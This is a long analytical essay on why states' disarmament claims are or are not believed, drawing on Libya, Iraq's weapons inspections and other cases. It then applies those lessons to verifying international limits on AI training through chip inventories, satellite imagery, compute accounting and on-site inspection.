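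It is doubtful that keeping his weapons programme would have saved Qaddafi, because Libya was so far from a bomb in 2003 that it might well not have had one by 2011. But other governments could still conclude that disarming was dangerous. Common Dreams' *Libya intervention more questionable rear view mirror* (April 2013) described North Korea as feeling that his fate had vindicated its decision to build nuclear weapons. Hard-liners in Iran were citing Libya that week to argue against any concessions in their own nuclear talks.

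This is a journalist's account of what they thought, and both groups could have reached their conclusions without Libya. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before the intervention. In Iran, the hard-liners lost that argument, and the government accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

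## Why are some states that have nothing left to hide not believed?

Libya convinced the American government that it had declared all its chemical weapons when it had not. Iraq, by contrast, had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme by 2003, and its officials said so, but the United States and its allies invaded that March to end the programmes they believed it had.

Governments across Europe and the Middle East, not only those that wanted war, suspected Iraq of having weapons or programmes, according to the University of Oslo political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2023). She has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors, and she traces the suspicion to the way Iraq disarmed.

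### Disarmament without witnesses

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors could go anywhere. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of everything except the nuclear programme, which went to a special IAEA team. The sanctions imposed after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait would continue until the Council decided that Iraq had complied. That decision was not automatic, and several Council members had just fought a war against Iraq.

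Iraq's weapons scientists advised a full confession, because Iraq could not hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Kelley recalls that the first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA had been inspecting before the war.

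The inspectors soon discovered the deception and photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis a dignified way out, suggesting they had perhaps read the UN resolution differently. The Iraqis insisted they had no such programme, then admitted to one within days. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat".

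Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. It destroyed them in secret that year, along with many of the records. This was real disarmament, but Iraq could no longer prove how much it had destroyed. Suppose inspectors know that a country made 10,000 shells, fired 6,000 and handed over 3,000. If it secretly blew up the other 1,000 and burned the paperwork, the inspectors cannot account for 1,000 shells, just as they couldn't if the shells were hidden in a warehouse. South Africa had also dismantled its bombs in secret, but inspectors could still weigh the uranium and read fifteen years of plant records.

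Several Iraqi officials later independently gave the same reason for the secrecy. They had feared an attack if they admitted to still more weapons that foreigners didn't know about.

Kelley roughly estimates that the nuclear team alone spent 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, a hundred times what the weapons work in South Africa took. The inspectors also destroyed some evidence themselves. They expected to have as little as 90 days, so they broke up centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how the Iraqi designs had evolved. Even so, by 1992, according to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that only the accounting remained. But Iraq had already destroyed much of the evidence needed for that accounting.

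### The confession of 1995

Iraq had hidden its biological programme better than its other weapons programmes, but by early 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it, since Iraq had admitted to everything else. Kamil warned that this would reopen every file, because Iraq had concealed its biological weapons within its declarations about chemical ones. They settled on a compromise that nobody was likely to believe, and in July Iraq said it had produced biological agents in large quantities but had never put them into weapons.

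On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan. According to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of why Iraq cooperated when it did, officials did not know what he would reveal, so they gathered the documents they had been hiding and locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm. They then hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995.

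At the time, the documents made Iraq look worse. They showed more extensive work on biological bombs and warheads than the UN had suspected, and Western analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq was even better at hiding things than they had thought. In the earlier calculation, a clean inspection lowered the estimated probability of a violation from 40% to about 17% when inspectors had a 70% chance of detecting one, but only to 37.5% when they had a 10% chance. Learning that inspectors had missed a large programme for four years would move an observer's estimate from 17% towards 37.5%. A state that confesses to past cheating may therefore look more likely to be cheating now, even if it has stopped.

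UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden things, so it asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

### Cooperation before the invasion

Inspectors returned in November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby. Iraq had a few weeks to produce a new declaration, which ran to thousands of pages. The Iraqis who wrote it were so afraid of including anything that might count as a violation that they removed some historical information Iraq had declared before. Others then accused Iraq of failing to make a full disclosure. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) predicted that Iraq would use the document to gain time.

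Iraqi officials ordered that inspectors be let in even without Iraqi escorts. They also told staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, and the officials only wanted to avoid a misunderstanding, but outsiders took the order as a sign that Iraq was sanitising its sites. Iraqi officials investigated the claims about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium imports and answered each one, but the IAEA took weeks to report their answers. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's chief scientific adviser, suggested ways to settle the remaining questions about 1991. Blix, by then the UN's chief inspector, thought this could be done within months, perhaps weeks.

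Kelley's team also searched Iraqi trading companies and collected a huge number of records. The records contradicted the claims that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme but did not stop the invasion.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

After the war, the most popular explanation was that Saddam had wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he still had the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, supported this explanation. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) reports that Saddam thought chemical weapons and missiles had saved him in the war with Iran in the 1980s, and that the UN's failure to clear Iraq made Iran hesitate. He compared exposing a country's weaknesses to striking a strong man on the wrist, which disables the whole arm.

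The evidence for a deliberate bluff is thin, and much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution. Even Ali Hassan al-Majid, the adviser who said Saddam was deceiving the world to avoid looking weak, added that he had never discussed deception as a policy. The same report says that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders considered Iran a long-term danger rather than an imminent one. Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff.

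Braut-Hegghammer points out that UN inspectors proposed a version of this bluffing theory in 1992, and that the same people were involved after the war. The later finding therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. Saddam may well have disliked revealing his weakness to Iran, but his government spent years telling the world that it had no weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff.

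### Protecting the palaces

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Koblentz, think Saddam was protecting himself, and they treat Iraq as a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. Throughout this period the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards, so inspectors who learned how it hid documents might also learn how to reach him.

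Iraq's fear that inspections would endanger Saddam's regime explains well which ones it obstructed. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites connected with Saddam's security, whereas a government that only wanted to look armed could have blocked inspectors anywhere. In recorded meetings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The trade-off does less to explain 1991, when Kamil was hiding weapons factories. Coe and Vaynman also go too far when they say the 2003 war would have been avoided without it. They argue that inspections could have satisfied the United States, because the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, after Saddam had fallen. When Iraq opened up in 2003 with Saddam still in power, the United States invaded anyway.

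### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) considers a government that has already lied. Revealing more provides fresh proof of its dishonesty and makes relief from sanctions less likely, but the sanctions also stay if it keeps denying. In Iraq, Kamil and Aziz were arguing about this choice in 1995, and their compromise made the country less believable than either a full confession or silence would have.

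Past crimes made the dilemma worse. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and its leaders often mentioned the Nuremberg trials as something they wanted to avoid. The security services had also carried out much of the secret destruction in 1991, so Iraq could not account for it convincingly without exposing them.

In early 2002 the Iraqi government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would break Iraq's non-proliferation commitments, expose former suppliers and reveal operational details of its missiles. In the thousands of pages that Braut-Hegghammer consulted, nobody objected that publication would reveal a current weapons programme.

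The other half of Braut-Hegghammer's explanation is disorder. By early 2003 Saddam wanted his officials to cooperate, but many didn't. The head of the agency that dealt with inspectors spent hours pleading with his staff. Some people had hidden documents and centrifuge designs, sometimes in their own gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for a new government. Not all of Saddam's senior officials believed him when he said Iraq had no weapons, and he kept asking whether any programmes were still running. Braut-Hegghammer takes his questions as a sign that he could not control his scientists.

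After years of orders to conceal, Saddam's staff could not easily tell whether a new order to cooperate was sincere, and foreign governments had much the same problem. Iraq's government was so disorderly that a hidden blueprint was far from proof that he had ordered someone to hide it, but outsiders who assumed he controlled everything would have taken it as proof.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly accepts that Iraq faced the cheater's dilemma but thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He sees the assurance dilemma as the main obstacle, because the United States never convinced Iraq that compliance would end the punishment.

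To test the idea, Pauly judged how Iraq's leaders saw the threats and assurances they faced in each period:

| Period | Credibility of assurances | Credibility of threats | Severity of threats | Did Iraq make concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | low | high | low | no |
| 1991 | high | high | high | yes |
| 1991–93 | medium | high | high | yes |
| 1994 | low | high | high | no |
| 1995 | medium | high | medium | yes |
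| 1996–98 | low | high | medium | no |
| 2002 | low | higher | high | yes |
| 2003 | lower | higher | higher | no |

Until 1998 the threats against Iraq were always credible, so their credibility cannot explain why Iraq made concessions in some periods and not in others. Each change in Iraq's behavior does match a change in the credibility of the assurances it received.

Saddam's recorded conversations show his growing frustration. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In early 1995, when UNSCOM raised the subject of missiles again, he said that a file people kept reopening had never been closed. In 1998, fearing that his colleagues might suspect otherwise, he told them that Iraq had "nothing; not even one screw". By then he thought sanctions would continue whether or not Iraq admitted inspectors.

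American officials had given Saddam Hussein good reason to think that disarming would not end the sanctions on Iraq. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Rolf Ekéus, who led the UN weapons inspection body UNSCOM until 1997, later said that lifting sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders.

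The match in the table between concessions and assurances is weaker evidence than it looks. Pauly judged both, partly from the same conversations. Saddam complained about bread while Iraq was still hiding its biological programme, so his complaint is weak evidence of how the Council would have treated real compliance. The big disclosures of 1995 followed Kamil's defection, and Pauly himself explains that Iraq made them because it thought its secrets were already out. The table counts 2003 as a year without concessions, although both Kelley and Braut-Hegghammer describe extensive cooperation.

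Pauly also admits that the theory fails for 2002, when Saddam let inspectors back in without any credible promise of a reward. Desperation could explain this. If a leader would lose 100 by being overthrown and 3 by letting inspectors in, he should let them in even if it lowers the chance of an invasion only from 95% to 90%, because that reduction is worth 5 to him.

### Where the explanations conflict

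The bluff is hard to reconcile with the assurance dilemma, because in the first account Saddam wanted outsiders to keep doubting, while in the second he wanted to end their doubts but saw no way to benefit from it. The recordings favour the second account. The remaining explanations mostly apply to different years. At first Saddam probably wanted to keep his options open. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalls an order to resume work immediately after the war, although Saddam soon dropped the idea. Fear of punishment for past lies shaped what Iraq disclosed up to 1995, Saddam's personal security mattered most from 1996 to 1998, and disorder mattered most in 2002 and 2003.

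Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer disagree most about whether better American promises would have helped. Pauly's table suggests that they might not have been enough, because it rates American assurances as highly credible in 1991, the year Iraq lied about its programmes and destroyed the evidence. A promise to lift sanctions did not protect officials who feared air strikes or a trial. Better promises also could not have restored the records by the time Iraq wanted to tell the truth.

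### What Saddam meant to do next

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and the economy recovered. It believed he would have concentrated on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons while developing a nuclear capability in stages. The group found no written plan and no team of planners. It relied mainly on what Saddam's lieutenants said they had understood from his occasional remarks.

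This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that scientists who proposed new weapons work after 1998 were told not to proceed because it would violate UN resolutions. Saddam was complying because of the sanctions and probably meant to stop when they ended. Suspicious governments were therefore wrong that Iraq had weapons, but may well have been right that Saddam wanted them. That was a good reason to keep inspectors in the country after lifting the sanctions, but it was not evidence that Iraq had weapons in 2003. Iraq had accepted such long-term monitoring in November 1993.

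The claim that Iraq had nothing left to hide is also only roughly true. Iraq kept developing a biological weapons plant at Al Hakam after 1991, and destroyed its remaining biological facilities under UN supervision only in 1996. Between 2004 and 2011 American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s, so even an honest declaration in 2002 would probably have been incomplete.

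### Minds already made up

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve its future options, rather than because it feared revealing past misdeeds. That judgement was sensible at the time, but according to Braut-Hegghammer nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq became more open. In a review that the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the CIA faulted its own analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". According to an extract in Time, analysts give heavy weight to the knowledge that a party has deceived effectively before.

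Coe and Vaynman say that by 2002, American analysts were relying almost entirely on presumption when they judged that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. They had little direct evidence, but this did not surprise them because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things.

A strong prior belief can survive a lot of evidence. If an official is 99% sure that a country is cheating, a clean inspection with an 80% chance of detection lowers that only to about 95%. It takes three such inspections, each independent of the others, to bring it below half. If the official is completely certain, no number of clean inspections will change that belief. In a debate on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake argued that the Bush administration was in roughly this position, since everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons.

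Inspections matter even less if the war was about something other than weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into a security school, which thinks the main motive was the danger from Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it was to preserve and extend American dominance. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, also writing on Duck of Minerva, say the war was meant to prevent suspected nuclear arming. If they are right, more convincing openness might have prevented the war, but it probably could not have if the hegemony school is right. Whatever the original motive, compliance was no longer enough by the end. Pauly reports that George W. Bush said publicly in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and privately in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

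### American laboratories, Soviet visitors

A government may also have an interest in not believing the evidence. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous programme. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American biological sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme. One of the visitors, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, moved to the United States the following year and took the name Ken Alibek. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he says the visit convinced him that the Americans had no offensive programme, but that the official Soviet report accused them of having one.

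Alibek is a single witness, and as a defector he had reason to please his new country. But the motive he implies is plausible. Soviet officials had justified their programme by saying that the Americans had one too, so a report that found no American programme would have threatened their own work. They may also have sincerely suspected the Americans of hiding weapons work inside civilian institutes, as they had done themselves.

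A 1992 agreement between Russia, the United States and Britain extended the visits to private companies. In 1994 Russian teams went to British and American sites, including two Pfizer plants. One of these, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a wartime factory for anthrax bombs before Pfizer made antibiotics there. Equipment that grows microbes for antibiotics could also grow them for weapons, so an empty bomb store would not have satisfied a visitor determined to be suspicious. The visits lapsed soon afterwards, with neither side satisfied about the other.

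### Why the visit to Kumchang-ni worked

The American visit to the North Korean tunnels at Kumchang-ni in 1999 had a better outcome, partly because the suspicion was specific enough to settle by measuring one set of tunnels, without answering every question about North Korea's past. Unlike the Soviet officials, who had an interest in rejecting the evidence, the American government also had reason to welcome a clean result, because a violation would have wrecked the agreement it had negotiated in 1994.

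The timing also helped, because the food aid and the potato project came with access and didn't depend on a finding of innocence. North Korea therefore didn't have to trust the Americans to reward it after the inspection, which largely avoided the assurance dilemma. But like any payment for access, this made the invitation weaker evidence that the state had nothing to hide, and it might encourage a government to dig more suspicious tunnels.

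### What the receiver has to do

Openness works only if the governments that receive the evidence can change their minds and are willing to reward compliance once they have. Suppose a compliant state values being believed and rewarded at 10, and the harm from opening up at 3. If there is a 60% chance that inspections will persuade outsiders, and a 40% chance that they will then deliver the reward, the expected benefit of opening is only 2.4, so the state stays closed. If outsiders, once persuaded, were 90% likely to deliver the reward, the expected benefit would be 5.4 and the state would open. If outsiders never reward openness, innocent states will therefore refuse inspections just as guilty ones do.

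Governments should decide in advance what evidence would be enough to change their minds. A state that has destroyed its records cannot account for every shell, so governments need to decide how many missing shells would matter militarily. They should also judge a state's admissions about the past separately from what it has now. An amnesty for anything declared by a certain date might have made Kamil's advice less attractive in 1991, although it would be hard to extend to officials who had tested weapons on prisoners.

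The Security Council was divided over when to reward Iraq. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions in steps, while the United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament first. Smaller, earlier rewards would have shown Iraq that disclosure brought benefits, and the Council could have withdrawn them if Iraq cheated. But Iraq might have used the money from eased sanctions to rearm. The Iraq Survey Group says that Saddam corrupted the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and used the proceeds to undermine sanctions and improve factories with possible weapons uses. Easing sanctions in steps would therefore have required inspectors to stay after the sanctions ended.

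The reward Saddam wanted most was to stay in power. A foreign government can hardly guarantee that, as Qaddafi's fate later showed, but it can avoid ruling it out. From October 1998, American law called for Saddam's removal regardless of what the inspectors found.

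## What could openness about data centers and training runs show?

No international agreement yet limits AI training, so no state has had to prove that it is keeping to a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the FLOP used in training runs, and members would check one another by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for, which is much more than the two governments have agreed to so far.

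### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

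Later that week Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for AI incidents and set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" where the American version uses "super intelligence". By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

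The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance, a less established outlet, reported that they had also agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

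The announced terms of the dialogue and the channel include no inspections, and neither government has accepted a limit on chips or training that inspectors could check. The pledge about military decisions is at least something a state could break in secret, but it is about as informative as North Korea's denial over Kumchang-ni, because a violator would make the same pledge. Opening data centers wouldn't show whether a state is keeping the pledge, because counting chips doesn't show who gives the order to fire.

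### What a state would have to prove

Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examine how broad goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". Under a cap on training, a state would want to prove three such claims:

- it has a stated number of AI chips in stated places;
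- a particular training run stayed within the cap;
- it has no undeclared sites and has carried out no undeclared runs.

Arms inspectors distinguish between a declaration being correct and being complete. The chip list and the training record have to be correct, and the last claim is that they are also complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division between declared and undeclared uses of compute. It also separates two ways a declaration can be incomplete. A known data center may be doing more than its owner admits, or the state may have data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that outsiders don't know about.

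As with weapons, a state will find it hardest to prove that its declaration is complete. Inspectors can check a chip list or a training record by starting from what the state gives them, but they need information from another source to check that no other chips or training runs exist. The OPCW's inspectors in Libya did not have such information.

It is also hard to know how much data center capacity a country has. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 1,000 facilities belonging to more than 60 companies, with a total capacity above 24 gigawatts. They sell this kind of data, so they have some interest in stressing how bad the other estimates are. Somebody still has to work out which of these facilities matter to an AI agreement, though most probably don't.

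Unlike nerve gas, AI chips can be made in very few factories, so outsiders can estimate how many exist without relying on the state's declaration. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. They also expect that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over many smaller sites, which would make any single building less important.

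### The arithmetic of a training run

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and the company says they averaged 40% of their maximum speed. Engineers call this percentage utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run used

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

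If the cap is 5 × 10^26, the run complied. Inspectors may not be able to confirm every figure, but each one they do confirm lowers the most that the run can have used:

| What inspectors have confirmed | Most the run can have used |
|---|---|
| The number and type of chips | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year |
| Also that the run lasted 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Also that utilization was 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

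With a cap of 5 × 10^26, the inspectors need some evidence about utilization, because the chips would have exceeded the cap in 90 days if they ran above 64% of their maximum speed. With a cap of 10^27, the chip count and the dates would be enough, and the inspectors would not need to see the company's records. A state that wants to reveal little therefore has a reason to stay well below the cap.

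These bounds hold only if no other chips contributed to the run. The parties must also agree on what "maximum speed" means, because many chips work about twice as fast when they store numbers less precisely.

Even if the company proves that its declared run complied, most of its chip-hours for the year remain unexplained. The 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and the declared run used 216 million. A secret run that reached the cap at 40% utilization would need about 347 million, which fits easily into the remaining 660 million. To rule out such a run, the company has to account for those hours too, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The company keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the company then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

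A cautious inspector would assume that a secret run could reach 100% utilization and so need only 139 million chip-hours. The company would then have to account for at least 84% of the year's chip-hours. If a country had ten such data centers and could combine them, 139 million hours would be only 1.6% of the national total, and the operators together would have to account for more than 98%. Any register would be hard to keep that accurately, and small measurement errors in South Africa's depleted uranium caused the same difficulty.

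None of these figures shows what the company trained the model to do. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a model that answers customers' letters or one that finds weaknesses in other countries' computer networks, with the same chips, dates and utilization. Somebody would have to look at the training data or test the finished model to find out which. Scher and Thiergart point out that the testers would need to be sure they had been given the right model, and that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

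A cap on operations is also only a stand-in for the danger governments fear. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect proof that a run stayed under the cap would not show that the cap was set at the right level. If researchers found training methods three times as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a model that used to require 1.5 × 10^27, so the danger could keep growing even if every state complied.

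### Chip inventories and purchase records

The simplest form of openness is a list of each chip's type, serial number and location, which other governments can compare with the sellers' records.

The type of chip declared matters as much as the number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips, which were on sale until April 2025. For training, they were equivalent to only about 224,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which analysts use as a standard unit and which perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. But for answering users' questions, an H20 is arguably better than an H100. A declaration of "1.5 million chips" that omitted the type would therefore be accurate but of little use.

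According to ChinaTalk, China has legally bought foreign chips equivalent to more than 460,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 395,000 to 570,000. That range spans 175,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole cluster in the example and enough to complete the example's training run in 51 days. Nvidia and other sellers could presumably narrow the range by disclosing their sales records. But those records would not cover smuggled chips, or chips from Chinese factories unless those factories disclosed their records too.

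Inventories require only bookkeeping, so states could exchange them now. They show what a state owned on a given day, but not how the state used it. They also have to record what happens to old chips. A company that scraps 10,000 chips without witnesses will later struggle to account for them, as Iraq did with its shells, even if it shredded every one.

Engineers have proposed chips that could help prove their location by sending coded replies to requests from servers in known places. The servers would time each reply. If one arrives within a thousandth of a second of the request, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart like this method because it needs no site visit and can reveal only the chip's general area. It is not ready, because the replies can be trusted only if the key inside the chip stays secret, and they think chips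 would probably need better protection against tampering first.

### Power use and satellite images

States can also declare their data centers, and outsiders can check the list against overhead imagery. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where it can be seen from above.

Epoch AI, an American research group, showed in November 2026 how much outsiders can learn about a data center without the owner's help. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes its study of a large campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The researchers bought satellite photographs and recorded the number, size and type of cooling units. One zone had so few that its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips.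 Four buildings elsewhere had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In one photograph, water vapour appeared to be rising from a cooling tower, and in another, the fans had left coloured ghost images, which meant they were turning. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

The photographs didn't show what was inside, so the researchers estimated it from the dates when the buildings seemed to have opened and Huawei's estimated chip sales about four months earlier. Their estimate was about 113,000 operating chips, nearly all Ascend 910Cs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

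The 90% range around that estimate runs from 36,000 to 141,000. At 40% utilization for 90 days, 36,000 H100s would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 141,000 would perform 4.4 × 10^26, so outsiders can estimate the largest run the site could carry out in that time only to within a factor of four. They can be fairly confident that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but they can't be confident that it would need more than four months to reach a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

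Huawei could remove most of that uncertainty by letting inspectors in to count the chips. The inspectors could still compare the company's figures with the estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the chips now running need 170 megawatts, which works out at about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. If the meter showed a steady 170 megawatts, that reading and the photographs would support a declaration of 110,000 chips, but a company that declared 60,000 would have to explain where nearly half the electricity was going.

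Neither can show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Huawei's documents suggest that many of the servers are meant for both. Satellite images are available to anyone who can pay for them, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods. They work best on sites someone has already thought to look at. Epoch AI searched China's main data center regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That search is good evidence about large campuses in those regions, but much weaker evidence about everywhere else.

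### Inspectors in the building

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Inspectors can check a chip count with a small sample, because a violator would need thousands of chips for a large run. The formula the IAEA uses to decide how many containers to check in a warehouse also works for chips in racks. If a company declares 100,000 chips and has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 299 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only ten, they would need to check almost 26,000 for the same chance, but ten chips are far too few for a large run.

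Inspectors who stay on site can do more than count. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes having them work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, with access to company data, hardware and research projects and the right to question employees. It compares a secret training run in these conditions to a plane trying to take off without air traffic control noticing. That seems fair for the buildings where the inspectors work, but they could miss a run at a site they don't know about.

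Access of this kind can stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet, as Scher and Thiergart also argue. But the more inspectors see of a company's work, the more they could steal, and if a state refused to admit them, other governments would struggle to tell whether it was hiding a training run or protecting a trade secret. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a breach in itself. Other governments would then not need to know the reason for a refusal. Before signing, a state with valuable secrets would need to know exactly how much access it was promising.

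### Recomputing part of the run

Inspectors can test a training record by repeating some of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If a company hands over two successive copies, with the data and code it used in between, inspectors can start from the earlier copy, repeat the same steps and check whether they get the later one. The match may not be exact, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and tiny differences build up. The parties therefore have to agree on how much difference to allow.

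Inspectors can check a training run by repeating only part of it. Suppose the company divides the record of its run into 1,000 segments and inspectors recompute 20 of them, chosen at random. This takes 2% of the original compute, which 2,000 of the same chips could supply in 90 days. If 100 segments were false, the inspectors would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If only ten were false, the chance would be 18%.

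A successful check is strong evidence that the declared run happened as described. But the segments must form an unbroken chain from an untrained model to the finished one, or the company could have left out earlier training. Recomputing a declared run doesn't reveal an undeclared one, except by helping to account for the chip-hours.

This method is not ready for use between rivals. It needs a computing centre that both sides trust with a company's data and code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Researchers also have to develop tests that detect false records designed to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems.

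### Devices that watch the chips

Monitoring devices could cover the time between visits, as cameras and seals do in nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues describe three places to put them:

| Where the device sits | What it records | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Traces of the work the chip has done | Serious security problems, including suppliers that one side may not trust; owners may have to replace older chips |
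| On the cables between chips | Data passing from one chip to another | Nobody has shown how to confirm from this data that only the declared work took place |
| Outside the chips, for example on the power supply | Physical measurements such as power use | Engineers can't yet predict well enough what honest work should look like |

Features built into the chip could eventually leave the least room for error. Some are already common because cloud companies use them to protect customers' data, but no one has shown that they would withstand a determined government with physical access to the chips. Devices outside the chip have the advantage that engineers could add them to hardware companies already own.

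A simpler approach would limit what chips can do instead of recording it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its internal numbers. For a model with a trillion such numbers, one full set of corrections at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user takes up about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting chips communicate freely within small groups, perhaps of 128, while restricting the connection between groups. The groups could still answer questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to read the company's code. This looks the most practical of the technical proposals, though it suits a data center whose owner is willing to use it only for serving customers.

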